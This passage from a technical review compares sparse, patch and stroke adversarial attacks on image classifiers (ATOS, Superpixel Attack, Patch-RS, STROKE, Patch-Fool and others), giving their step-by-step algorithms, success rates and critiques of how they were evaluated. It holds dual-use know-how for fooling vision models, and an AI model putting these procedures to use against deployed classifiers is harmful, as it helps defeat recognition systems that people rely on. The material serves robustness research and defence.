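On sTRADES, the network trained to resist scattered changes, the full set of attacks in *Sparse-PGD* left 61.7% of pictures correctly classified with 20 scattered pixels, but only 46.7% with two 3 by 3 patches. This is surprising because two patches cover at most 18 pixels, so the 20-pixel limit also allows any change made with them, and the best scattered attack should do at least as well. On at least 15% of the pictures, the scattered search must have missed adversarial examples that were easier to find when the search was restricted to patches.

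### ATOS and the smoothed count

A count of groups jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as one pixel changes, so its gradient gives no guidance. ATOS, by Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, replaces the jump with a smooth curve:

`penalty = sum of 1 − exp(−N(G)² / (2σ²)) over all groups G`

When σ is large, the penalty behaves like squared distortion. As σ shrinks, it approaches a count of changed groups:

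| Distortion in the group | σ = 1 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.118 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.118 | 1.000 |

ATOS minimises the loss plus this penalty by gradient descent. A second penalty can limit the largest changes. The attack starts with a large σ and reduces it in stages, usually by half, with 200 steps at each stage. Rounding to whole brightness levels at the end sets the smallest changes to exactly zero. If the attack fails, it restarts with more weight on the loss. Heshmati and colleagues prove that the method converges to a stationary point under certain conditions, but that point may not be the best solution.

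The overlapping groups keep the changes together. On ImageNet, ATOS uses 16-by-16-pixel windows with a stride of 2, so a pixel away from the edges belongs to 64 groups. Changing a pixel right next to it affects at most eight more groups, while changing a distant one affects another 64.

The penalties lead to different preferences among the same perturbations. With non-overlapping groups and σ = 1, they compare as follows:

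| Perturbation | Sum of distortions | Count | Smoothed count | Limit of two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group with distortion 4 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 | Allowed |
| One group with distortion 8 | 8 | 1 | 1.00 | Allowed |
| Four groups with distortion 2 each | 8 | 4 | 3.46 | Not allowed |

The sum treats the last two perturbations as equally bad, while the count strongly prefers the single group.

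Heshmati and colleagues compared ATOS with StrAttack, using the least likely label as the target in the hardest tests:

| Classifier and goal | StrAttack: success | StrAttack: pixels changed | ATOS: success | ATOS: pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network, untargeted | 100% | 170 | 100% | 101 |
| ResNet-152, untargeted | 100% | 9,324 | 100% | 1,342 |
| ResNet-152, least likely label | 97.9% | 22,894 | 100% | 3,455 |
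| Transformer, least likely label | 100% | 17,672 | 100% | 3,829 |

ATOS's largest changes were also smaller in all four tests, so it didn't achieve this sparsity by changing each pixel more.

ATOS's lead over GSE, a newer group-sparse attack, is less clear. When the attacks didn't have to keep changes small, untargeted attacks on ResNet-152 changed 558 pixels on average with GSE and 666 with ATOS, though GSE failed on 1.6% of pictures. On the transformer, GSE changed 374 pixels and ATOS changed 860. The paper also gives 860 as the average number of 8 by 8 windows that ATOS touched on the transformer. The two averages are very unlikely to be equal, so one may be a copying error.

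The homotopy attack did much worse in these tests than in its developers' own. It succeeded on 63% of CIFAR-10 images in untargeted attacks, whereas Zhu and colleagues had reported 100% in targeted attacks, which are normally harder. Zhu and colleagues also found it about six times as fast as StrAttack on CIFAR-10, while Heshmati and colleagues found it more than a thousand times slower. Differences in tuning, batching and the version tested could contribute to these discrepancies, so a ranking of these attacks from any one paper needs independent confirmation.

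### Do the regions explain the classifier?

The papers on StrAttack, the homotopy attack and ATOS all suggest that grouped perturbations reveal what a classifier relies on. Some of the examples are persuasive. To turn a handwritten 4 into a 3, StrAttack mostly changed the pixels where the strokes of a 3 would go. To turn a goose into a sorrel horse, it changed a small area on the goose's head.

Xu and colleagues also measured how much of the perturbation fell inside the area that a class activation map marked as important:

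`score = distortion inside the marked area / total distortion`

Over 500 ImageNet pictures, the average score was 0.77 for StrAttack and 0.65 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The difference is some evidence that grouping moves changes towards the area marked by the map, but the scores are hard to interpret without knowing how large that area was. Distortion is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a perturbation spread evenly over the picture would score 0.71 if the map marked half of it. A comparison with randomly placed groups would show how much of the 0.77 comes from the choice of region.

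The researchers got a smaller improvement, which they say does not seem significant, when they used a saliency map like JSMA's instead. ATOS scored higher than StrAttack on the same kind of measure. But the map and the attacks all use gradients from the same network. An attack limited to a few groups of pixels will tend to choose those with large gradients, which the map also marks. The map and the attacks could therefore agree even if the gradients had little to do with how the network recognises a goose.

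Better transfer to other networks would be more independent evidence, because features of the object itself should matter to several classifiers. StrAttack's perturbations transferred somewhat better to six other networks, putting the target among the top five labels 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 15% to 25% for Carlini and Wagner's. However, StrAttack's ImageNet perturbations were also stronger, which could explain the advantage.

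The grouping rule affects where the changes fall. Zhu and colleagues observed that their ungrouped attack sometimes chose pixels away from the object, while the grouped version usually covered the areas marked in the activation map. They explain that a single background pixel can be very useful to an attack, but a group has to be useful in total. The classifier was the same in both cases, so whether a region falls on the object depends partly on the size of the groups. Photographs also tend to have their main object near the centre, so a compact region there will often overlap it by chance.

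Heshmati and colleagues make cautious claims about ordinary networks, where ATOS's changes fell only partly on the object and, on the transformer, followed its grid of patches. They make a stronger claim about adversarially trained networks, where the changes can look like parts of the target object. They call the resulting pictures counterfactual explanations, meaning that the pictures show what would have to be different for the network to choose another label. The published illustration uses two photographs and two such networks. With "snail" as the target, the two networks led to different pictures, so each explanation applies to one network rather than to snails in general.

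An unexpected region may be more informative than one that covers the object. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a photograph labelled "killer whale", the altered region seems to correspond to the whale's trainer. They suggest that the network had learned to associate the two, and the activation map was consistent with this. Painting over the trainer and, separately, an equally large part of the background would test this without relying on gradients.

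## The shape of the regions: squares, superpixels and strokes

Most of the attacks described so far build their regions from squares, which are easy to lay out but don't follow the outlines of objects in the image. A single square can contain half an eye and a piece of the wall behind it. Some attacks use other shapes, such as patches of similar colour or thin lines.

### Superpixels

The Superpixel Attack alters the whole image and uses superpixels only as the units it updates. Oe and colleagues posted a preprint in September 2023, so the newest attack they compare it with dates from 2022.

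The attack finds its superpixels with an algorithm called SLIC, which needs no queries. SLIC places centres at equal intervals over the picture and assigns each pixel to the centre it is closest to. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. "Closest" takes both colour and position into account:

`distance = colour difference + α × number of pixels apart`

Suppose a pixel at the edge of a red sign is 5 pixels from a centre on a grey wall and 9 pixels from a centre on the sign. Its colour differs from the wall's by 60 and from the sign's by 2. With α = 10, the distances are 110 and 92, so the pixel joins the sign's superpixel. With α = 1,000, they are 5,060 and 9,002, so it joins the wall's. At that setting colour has little effect, and the superpixels become a grid of squares.

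Oe and colleagues used this setting to test which shapes work best. They described each way of dividing the picture with two measures. The first is compactness:

`compactness = 4π × area / perimeter²`

A circle scores 1, a 4 by 4 square 0.79 and a 1 by 16 strip 0.17. The second is the variation in colour within each area, averaged over all areas:

`colour variation = square root of (sum of squared colour differences from the area's mean) / number of pixels`

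If every pixel differs from the mean by 10, an area of 100 pixels scores 1 and an area of 400 pixels scores 0.5. The measure therefore favours large areas and is fair only for comparing divisions with areas of similar size.

The researchers ran the same search with ten values of α, with and without forcing each superpixel to be connected. Negative values of α group pixels that are far apart. The target was a ResNet-18 trained to resist attacks, and each attack had 500 iterations. Superpixels that were both compact and uniform in colour gave the highest success rates. Only the division of the image changed, so this is fairly clean evidence that shape matters, but it comes from one network and one random seed. Compact, uniform superpixels may work better because pixels of similar colour often belong to the same part of an object, so the classifier may respond to them in the same way. Changing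 them together would then cause less of the cancellation that weakens large blocks.

The full attack goes as follows:

1. Make every value in the picture ε brighter, then reverse the whole change. The attack always keeps this first reversal, because it has no earlier loss to compare it with.
2. Divide the picture into at most four superpixels, and treat each one as a separate area in each colour channel.
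3. Go through the areas in random order. Reverse the change inside each one, query the picture, and keep the reversal unless the loss falls.
4. Multiply the maximum number of superpixels by four, run SLIC again, and return to step 3.

For a 224 by 224 picture, the schedule is:

| Maximum superpixels | Areas to test | Total queries so far | Average pixels per superpixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 1 | 1 | 50,176 |
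| 4 | 12 | 13 | 12,544 |
| 16 | 48 | 61 | 3,136 |
| 64 | 192 | 253 | 784 |
| 256 | 768 | 1,021 | 196 |

(SLIC sometimes returns fewer superpixels than the maximum, in which case the attack moves through the levels faster.)

The Parsimonious attack splits its existing blocks, so the old boundaries stay in place. SLIC segments the image from scratch at each level, so a misplaced boundary can disappear at the next level.

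Oe and colleagues compared the attack with four others on 19 ImageNet classifiers. After 1,000 iterations, it had the highest success rate on all 19, beating the best of the other attacks by 1.28 to 3.34 percentage points, with an average of 2.10. After 100 iterations, its average lead was 1.65 points, but on the one undefended network, a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 47.5% of pictures, compared with 50.1% for SignHunter. After 1,000 iterations, it succeeded on 87.3% on that network, 2.6 points more than Square Attack.

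SignHunter's early lead may come from its horizontal strips. Square Attack, which starts from vertical stripes, also did well on this network, reaching 47.6% after 100 iterations, compared with 33.9% for the Parsimonious attack, which uses square blocks. Striped patterns may be a good first guess against an undefended convolutional network.

The two-point lead is small but consistent, and it is larger than the average gap of 0.71 points between the best and second-best of the older attacks after 1,000 iterations. However, the Superpixel Attack differs from the others in its search rule as well as its shapes, so the superpixels may account for only part of the lead.

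An earlier white-box attack, presented in *Robust Superpixel-Guided Attentional Adversarial Attack* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2020), applies the same change to every pixel in a superpixel. Dong and colleagues objected that most perturbations are noisy, while natural pictures are locally smooth. They report that their perturbations survive defences based on image processing much better than those of existing attacks. This makes sense for a defence that blurs the picture, since averaging neighbouring pixels cancels fine noise but hardly affects a uniform change. The perturbations were also harder to detect with steganalysis, a set of methods for finding data hidden in images.

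### One square patch

Patch-RS, the patch version of Sparse-RS, may alter only one square, but it can give the pixels inside any colours. It has to find both a position and a pattern. Croce and colleagues alternate between the two:

1. Fill the patch with 1,000 overlapping squares of random sizes and extreme colours, and place it on the picture.
2. Make four attempts to improve the pattern. Each one paints a random square inside the patch in a random extreme colour, and the attack keeps it only if the loss improves.
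3. Make one attempt to move the patch, again keeping the move only if the loss improves.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

The changes get smaller as the search goes on. On a 224 by 224 image, the patch can at first move by up to 168 pixels in each direction, but by the end it hardly moves. The squares painted inside it also shrink, and the last updates change one colour channel of one pixel. Targeted attacks use larger patches and more queries, and try to move the patch only once every ten steps.

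With 10,000 queries, untargeted attacks using a 20 by 20 patch (400 pixels, or 0.8% of the picture) succeeded on 87.8% of pictures for VGG-16 and 79.5% for ResNet-50. Sparse-RS reached 94.6% on ResNet-50 with 50 pixels placed anywhere, so keeping the changes in one square makes the attack much harder, even with eight times as many pixels.

Access to gradients did not help much on ResNet-50, where LOAP, the white-box patch attack, succeeded on 82.2% of pictures, less than three percentage points more than Patch-RS. This may be because LOAP moves its patch only five pixels at a time and can get stuck in a poor area, while Patch-RS starts with long jumps. On VGG-16, though, LOAP reached 98.3%.

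Croce and colleagues also tried a frame two pixels wide around the edge of the picture. Its position is fixed, so the attack only has to find colours, but Square Attack's updates must fit inside the allowed area, which limits them to squares two pixels wide. Croce and colleagues instead let larger squares overlap the frame and painted only the part that fell inside it. On ResNet-50, this raised the success rate from 80.7% to 94.0%, which shows that the updates need to suit the shape of the allowed area. The frame covers 3.5% of the picture, so the result is not directly comparable with those for the patch.

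### Irregular pieces and strokes

*IMPACT* (Yang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) lets the search choose the number of patches as well as their shapes, positions and contents. The attack first uses differential evolution, the method behind the One-Pixel attack, to search for the mask and the contents together, then refines the contents with a second evolutionary search. Another algorithm merges nearby pieces into connected, irregular patches, so that an attacker could make them as physical objects. The attack encodes each candidate in a compressed form to keep the number of variables manageable.

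STROKE, the attack by Gupta and colleagues, uses a much simpler shape. Each stroke is a thin rectangle with a fixed length and width and a single colour, so the search only has to choose its centre, angle and colour. For untargeted attacks, the strokes are 24 pixels long, and one pixel wide at the 1% area setting or two pixels wide at the 2% setting. The attack first adds strokes and then replaces them:

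1. Draw 25 random strokes, and test each one separately on the current picture.
2. Keep the stroke that leaves the right label with the lowest probability, or gives the target label the highest.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until the strokes cover enough area.
4. Remove one stroke, and redraw the others in their original order.
5. Test 25 random replacements. Keep the best one if it improves on the removed stroke, and otherwise put the old stroke back.
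6. Move on to the next stroke, and continue until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

In the adding phase, the attack keeps the best of the 25 strokes it tries, even if all of them make the attack less effective. It can correct such choices later by replacing strokes, much as Sparse-RS does by swapping pixels. Without overlaps, 21 strokes of 24 by 1 pixels cover 1% of a 224 by 224 picture, so the adding phase takes about 525 queries, or 25 per stroke.

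In Gupta and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50 with strokes of 18 by 2 pixels, the replacement phase raised the success rate from 64.0% to 84.6% at the 1% setting and from 95.6% to 99.4% at the 2% setting. Some of this gain probably comes from extra queries, because the version without replacement stopped after adding its strokes. A fairer comparison would restart that version with new random strokes until it had used the same number of queries.

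### How the three attacks compare

The table shows success rates for untargeted attacks at a nominal 1% of the area with 5,000 queries, and for targeted attacks at a nominal 2% with 10,000 queries:

| Classifier | Goal | STROKE | IMPACT | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Untargeted | 90.0% | 87.2% | 82.4% |
| VGG-16 | Untargeted | 100% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| ViT-B/16 transformer | Untargeted | 95.2% | 85.6% | 80.2% |
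| ResNet-50 | Targeted | 43.0% | 57.8% | 20.0% |
| VGG-16 | Targeted | 80.0% | 35.4% | 30.8% |
| ViT-B/16 transformer | Targeted | 70.8% | 48.2% | 17.8% |

STROKE did best everywhere except in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, where IMPACT did better at both area settings and both query limits. IMPACT's 35.4% on VGG-16 may be an error, since it is barely higher than the 34.6% reported for half as many queries. Doubling the queries added 18 to 19 points on the other two networks.

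Gupta and colleagues took the IMPACT and Patch-RS figures from the IMPACT paper. When they ran Patch-RS themselves on ResNet-50, at the 1% setting with 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 83.3% of pictures, compared with 88.2% in the IMPACT paper. That 4.9-point difference is larger than STROKE's 2.8-point lead over IMPACT in the first row of the table.

A bigger problem is that the 1% and 2% settings limit the area covered in each picture for Patch-RS and IMPACT, but only the batch average for STROKE. In an untargeted attack, a picture gets no more strokes once its label changes, but it still counts towards the average. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures change label with 0.3% of their area covered. The other 20 keep getting strokes until the average reaches 1%, when strokes cover 3.8% of each.

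On VGG-16, STROKE needed an average of 231 queries, which is enough for about ten strokes, or 0.5% of the picture. The average altered area therefore cannot have reached the threshold. The area rule did not stop the attack from adding more strokes to the hardest pictures, although a separate cap on the number of strokes may have done so. The transformer results also suggest that the area setting did little to constrain the attack. With 5,000 queries, STROKE did slightly worse at 2% than at 1% (93.4% and 95.2%), whereas an effective limit would normally make the smaller area harder.

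This gives STROKE an advantage on difficult pictures, which account for the difference between an 87% and a 90% success rate. Its untargeted results therefore don't show that strokes beat patches of the same area. A direct test would count a success only if the strokes covered no more than 1% of that particular picture.

The averaging probably matters less in targeted attacks, which use strokes only six pixels long and so need about 84 strokes and 2,100 queries to cover 1% of a picture. With a limit of 5,000 queries at the 1% setting, the successful attacks averaged between about 2,450 and 2,850 queries on the three networks, so many of them probably succeeded after the adding phase had ended. By then, the size of the covered area would have been similar in most pictures. STROKE's large leads on VGG-16 and the transformer are therefore better evidence for its search than its untargeted results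 are.

The targeted results are further evidence that solid colours can do more than remove information. Single-colour strokes produced the target label more than twice as often as Patch-RS on all three networks, even though Patch-RS can paint any pattern inside its square. But on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures with 100 labels, STROKE produced the target label on 80.8% of pictures at a nominal 5% of the area, behind IMPACT with 90.1% and Patch-RS with 82.5%.

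Gupta and colleagues did run all three attacks on the same hardware for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, at the 2% setting with 10,000 queries:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

IMPACT took about 100 times as long as STROKE with almost the same number of queries, so nearly all the extra time must have gone into its own computations. This matters to a researcher who wants to test thousands of pictures on a local network, but much less to an attacker who has to pay an online service for each query.

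### Do the strokes need to be thin?

The attack works with other shapes too. Gupta and colleagues replaced the strokes with circles and ellipses of about the same area, at the 2% setting with 10,000 queries:

| Shape | Size in pixels | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 18 by 2 | 99.4% | 96.8% |
| Square | 6 by 6 | 93.0% | 96.0% |
| Circle | 6.8 across | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| Ellipse | 9.6 by 4.8 | 95.6% | 97.4% |
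| Ellipse | 13.6 by 3.4 | 95.2% | 97.6% |

The differences between shapes are too irregular to support a general preference for thin ones. Thin rectangles did best on ResNet-50, but the long ellipse did slightly worse than the circle. The square did almost four points worse than the circle, although a small square and a small circle cover nearly the same pixels. On the transformer, all the shapes were within two points of each other, and the circles needed 30% fewer queries than the rectangles.

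Colour made about as much difference as shape. On ResNet-50, STROKE succeeded on 98.4% of pictures when it could choose the colours and 95.2% when it could use only white, but using only white took 41% more queries. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from where it puts the strokes.

Thin strokes may be a disadvantage when an altered picture is photographed. In a preliminary test, Gupta and colleagues photographed altered pictures with a phone from 20 centimetres away. STROKE's success rate fell from 99% to 46%, and IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. A camera probably blurs lines one or two pixels wide more easily than larger patches.

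How well a defence works also depends on the shape of the changes it was designed to resist. STROKE succeeded on every picture against two ResNet-50 networks trained to resist faint changes over the whole picture. It needed an average of 381 queries for one and 243 for the other, fewer than the 796 it needed for the ordinary network. PatchGuard, a defence designed for patches, reduced STROKE's success rate to 55.2% and raised the average to 4,817 queries. It combines a network whose features each depend on a small part of the picture with a step that masks suspicious features.

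## How success changes with the number of regions

An attacker who may alter four patches instead of one can usually also change more pixels, in more parts of the image. Any of these differences could raise the success rate, so it helps to distinguish the number of separate patches (the count), the total number of pixels changed (the area), and how widely those pixels are scattered (the spread).

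The table shows two ways of going from one patch to four in a 224 by 224 picture with patches 16 pixels wide:

| Method | Patches | Pixels changed in each | Total pixels changed | Share of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add patches | 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.5% |
| Add patches | 2 | 256 | 512 | 1.0% |
| Add patches | 4 | 256 | 1,024 | 2.0% |
| Divide the pixels | 1 | 256 | 256 | 0.5% |
| Divide the pixels | 2 | 128 | 256 | 0.5% |
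| Divide the pixels | 4 | 64 | 256 | 0.5% |

Adding patches also increases the total area altered. Dividing the same pixels among more patches increases the spread but leaves the area unchanged. The spread can also change without changing the number of patches or the area, because four patches can lie close together or in the four corners of the image.

Few of the comparisons in earlier sections isolate the effect of the number of regions. The Region-Wise Attack's two-part regions had the same area as its one-piece regions, but the two-part version probably also tried more colours. The Saliency Attack changed 3.4% of values and the Parsimonious attack changed 100%, but the two attacks also used different search methods.

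### Reading the curve

Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, varied the count directly. They trained a ResNet-50 and DeiT-small, a vision transformer of similar size, with the same settings, so that differences in training would not distort the comparison. Their white-box attack could give the pixels in each patch any colours. The table shows the share of correctly classified images that it fooled, and the share of the remaining images that each extra patch added:

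| Patches | ResNet-50: fooled | ResNet-50: share of the rest | DeiT-small: fooled | DeiT-small: share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 31% | 61.5% | 62% |
| 2 | 59.3% | 41% | 95.4% | 88% |
| 3 | 77.1% | 44% | 99.9% | 98% |
| 4 | 87.2% | 44% | 100% | 100% |

On ResNet-50, the second patch added 28.7 percentage points to the success rate, the third 17.8 and the fourth 10.1. The gains shrank because fewer images were left to fool. Each later patch fooled a slightly larger share of the remaining images than the one before.

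The patches also seem to reinforce each other. Four independent attempts, each with a 30.6% chance of success, would fool 77% of images. In practice, separate attempts should fool fewer, because some images are harder to attack than others. The four-patch attack fooled 87.2%, so changing the patches together must have fooled some images that changing any one of them alone would not have.

A success curve can also flatten when every patch has the same effect on the margin. Suppose each patch lowers the margin by 0.2, and ten test images start with margins of 0.1 (five images), 0.3 (three) and 0.5 (two). One patch fools five images, two fool eight and three fool all ten, so the gains fall from 50 percentage points to 30 and then 20. To find out whether later patches have less effect, a researcher has to plot the margin as well as the success rate.

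In a black-box attack, the curve may also flatten because the attack runs out of queries. With a limit of 400 queries, a greedy search over 196 blocks can choose only two, so allowing five would give the same result. An attack like Sparse-RS, which alters its full allowance from the first query, could use all five and may be ahead at 400 queries. With several thousand queries, the greedy search can finish, and its more careful choices may put it ahead. The label-only attacks on CIFAR-10 showed such a reversal, with SparseEvo ahead of RLGPA after 1,000 queries and behind after 2,000. A curve for one query limit therefore can't show which method makes better use of extra regions.

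### Patch-Fool

In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested both adding patches and dividing a fixed number of pixels among several patches. Their white-box attack exploits a vision transformer's attention weights. The transformer turns each square of the image, usually 16 by 16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, the attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others, and several sets of weights, called heads, work in parallel.

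Patch-Fool scores square j by the total attention it receives:

`s(j) = sum of the attention weights on token j, over all heads and all tokens`

The attack uses the fifth layer because tokens in later layers contain so much information from other squares that they no longer correspond closely to one square. It then takes the squares with the highest scores and adjusts their pixels by gradient steps, with no limit on the size of the changes. These steps are meant to raise the classification loss and draw more attention to the altered squares. When the two goals conflict, the attack removes the part of the attention gradient that would lower the classification loss.

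On DeiT-B, a larger transformer, attacking one patch using only the classification loss left 22.1% of images correctly classified. Adding the attention term without that correction weakened the attack, leaving 63.5% correct, while adding it with the correction left 19.0%.

The next table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. Here the attack used only the classification loss:

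| Classifier | Choice of patches | 1 patch | 2 patches | 3 patches | 4 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | Attention | 6.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-S | Random | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | Attention | 22.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | Random | 24.8 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradients | 24.0 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| ResNet-50 | Random | 31.6 | 9.7 | 3.1 | 0.6 |

Two patches, or 1% of the picture, were enough to defeat both transformers almost completely. Choosing the patches by attention instead of at random helped by less than three points. The choice mattered more on ResNet-50, where it helped by 7.6 points with one patch but not at all with four. In LP-BFGS, the advantage of top-ranked pixels over random ones also shrank as the attack changed more pixels.

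The height of these curves depends on the attack as well as the classifier. Here, one randomly placed patch reduced DeiT-S's accuracy to 7.4%, while Gu and colleagues' one-patch attack on a network of the same design failed on 38.5% of images. The two studies used different optimisers and separately trained networks, so the figures are comparable only within each study.

### The same pixels in more patches

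Fu and colleagues then limited the attack to 0.5% of the pixels, or about 250, and varied the number of patches in which it could place them. A learned mask chose the pixels. The table again shows robust accuracy in percent:

| Patches allowed | Average pixels per patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 7.9 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 125 | 6.3 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 63 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 31 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
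| 16 | 16 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 8 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 64 | 4 | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| All 196 | 1.3 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

On ResNet-50, using four full patches instead of one lowered accuracy by 23 points, from 24.0% to 1.0%. Dividing 250 pixels among four patches lowered it by 17 points without increasing the total area. Using more patches and spreading them out, with no extra area, therefore gave about three quarters of the benefit of four full patches.

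DeiT-S's accuracy was already close to zero with one patch, so more patches could not lower it much. It rose slightly when the attack could use more than 16 patches. As with scattered pixels on the sTRADES network, the search must have missed perturbations that it found when it was allowed fewer regions.

The same problem is clearer with only 25 pixels. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 57.0% with one patch to 38.5% with 32 patches, then rose to 49.2% with all 196. DeiT-S's accuracy stayed between 65% and 69% throughout. So a few isolated pixels damaged the transformer less than the ResNet, although a full patch damaged it more.

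Extra patches also help the attack when the total distortion is fixed. At the smallest distortion limit that Fu and colleagues tested, going from one patch to four lowered accuracy from 67.2% to 53.5% on DeiT-S and from 49.8% to 22.8% on ResNet-50. Each patch had to change less as the count rose, but the attack could move some of its changes to more useful pixels.

### Patches that match the transformer's tokens

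Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, compared transformers with ResNets and with MLP-Mixer, which also divides the picture into tokens but combines them without attention. Their attack scores each block once by the size of its gradient (the square root of the sum of squares), selects the top K, and changes those by gradient steps until the label is wrong. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 300 ImageNet images. In the faint attacks, no value could change by more than 1/255:

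| Classifier | 256 scattered pixels | One 16 by 16 patch | 1 faint patch | 2 faint patches | 5 faint patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-224 | 6.0 | 13.6 | 68.8 | 50.8 | 15.3 |
| ViT-384 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 53.5 | 28.6 | 5.0 |
| DeiT | 4.7 | 17.3 | 72.4 | 46.8 | 6.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 14.0 | 19.9 | 67.4 | 55.8 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 23.6 | 49.5 | 69.1 | 55.1 | 32.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 1.3 | 26.6 | 54.8 | 32.9 | 11.6 |
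| MLP-Mixer | 6.0 | 26.9 | 63.8 | 37.9 | 6.0 |

When the changes were faint, one patch had a similar effect on most of the classifiers, but the differences grew as more patches were added. With five patches, accuracy was over 30% for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 but about 6% for DeiT and MLP-Mixer. When the patches could take any colours, two reduced the transformers' accuracy to zero.

ViT-384 looks especially weak partly because the researchers allowed three times as many altered patches for it as for the other networks. It takes larger images, so tripling the number of patches keeps the altered share of the area about the same.

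Scattering the pixels made the attack stronger on every network in the table except ViT-384. But ResNet-50 still had 14.0% accuracy with 256 scattered pixels altered, compared with 0.2% under Fu and colleagues' attack with about the same number. Joshi and colleagues ranked the pixels once, using one gradient, and chose them before the attack, whereas Fu and colleagues kept changing their mask during it. The different ResNet-50 versions may explain some of the gap, but results from a fixed ranking probably understate how effective an attack on scattered pixels can be.

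Patch size also mattered. With five patches smaller than a token, the transformers did about as well as the ResNets or better. As the patches approached 16 by 16 pixels, the ResNets did better. Larger patches do more damage partly because they cover more area, since five patches of 4 by 4 pixels cover 80 pixels and five of 16 by 16 cover 1,280. But the area at each size was the same for all the networks, so it does not explain why the ranking changed.

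A possible reason is that each of a transformer's tokens starts as a weighted sum of the pixel values in one square of the image. A 16 by 16 patch that fills a square gives the attacker complete control of that token. Moving the patch eight pixels both horizontally and vertically would spread it over four squares, and the attacker would control only a quarter of the terms in each sum, with the original pixels supplying the rest.

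Controlling one token can be enough because attention weights grow exponentially with token scores. If 196 tokens have equal scores, each receives 1/196 of the attention, or 0.5%. Raising one token's score by 5 makes its weight e^5, or 148, times that of each other token, so it receives 148 / (148 + 195) = 43% of the attention. Raising a second token's score by the same amount brings their combined share to only 60%. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) attributes the confident errors that adversarial patches cause in transformers to this diversion of attention.

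Gu and colleagues found signs of it in gradient maps. A patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for 2.0% of the total gradient on DeiT-small, but only 0.4% on ResNet-50. A single patch worked about equally well in any position on DeiT-tiny, but worked best near the centre on ResNet-18. This would explain why random placement weakened Patch-Fool so little on transformers.

These results come from attacks with full access to classifiers from 2021 and 2022. More recent tests of other kinds of patch had more mixed results. *Vision Transformers* (2025) found that patches made for convolutional networks could also fool transformers, but less often when the transformer had been trained on a larger and more varied set of images. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) tested ten ImageNet classifiers on patches combined with random noise. ResNet-18 had at most 3.4% accuracy, while the transformers ViT-B/16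 and Swin-Tiny kept much of the accuracy they had with patches alone.

Transformers may withstand noise better than convolutional networks because they can give damaged tokens less attention. When Gu and colleagues applied ordinary corruptions, such as noise and blur, to 96 of the 196 squares, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 18.2%. A transformer that is vulnerable to a few optimised patches can therefore still classify most images correctly when a larger number of patches are randomly damaged.

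### Location and distortion

Confining a perturbation to part of the picture can lower its total distortion, but the effect depends on the part. Ozbulak, Peck and colleagues (2020), in *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces Lp Norms of Adversarial Examples*, started with 2,000 adversarial examples for each pair of networks, made on one and able to fool the other. They repeated the attack inside masks covering 17%, 28% or 45% of the pixels, in a central square, a frame around the edge or random positions. At about 17% of the pixels, the averages for two pairs were:

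| Area altered | ResNet-50 to VGG-16: total distortion | ResNet-50 to VGG-16: largest change | AlexNet to ResNet-50: total distortion | AlexNet to ResNet-50: largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 3.76 | 0.02 | 6.39 | 0.05 |
| Central square | 2.79 | 0.06 | 5.33 | 0.11 |
| Random pixels | 3.81 | 0.08 | 7.41 | 0.13 |
| Frame | 4.32 | 0.11 | 10.10 | 0.20 |

The square lowered total distortion by 26% for the first pair and 17% for the second, though it roughly doubled or tripled the largest change. Random pixels are the most spread out, but their results fell between those of the square and the frame. Location therefore mattered more than spread in this test, so a study comparing compact patches with scattered pixels has to control for patch location.

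The averages include only the examples that still fooled the second network. Depending on the pair of networks, 52% to 73% of examples did so when the attack could alter 17% of pixels, compared with 75% to 83% when it could alter 45%. The smaller masks may therefore look better because their averages exclude the hardest pictures.

Ozbulak and colleagues say that enlarging the area raises total distortion for the central square and lowers it for the frame and random pixels. In their table, distortion falls for the frame and random pixels only in examples made on AlexNet. In those made on VGG-16 or ResNet-50, distortion was higher at 45% than at 17% with all three masks.

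The attack method probably explains much of this. Each step changes every allowed value by the same amount, whether or not the change is useful, so distortion grows with the square root of the area. For attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, widening the central square from 90 to 150 pixels raised average distortion from 2.79 to 4.65, the same 1.67-fold increase as in the width. An attack that minimised distortion would not need more distortion in a larger area.

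### Density and transfer to other networks

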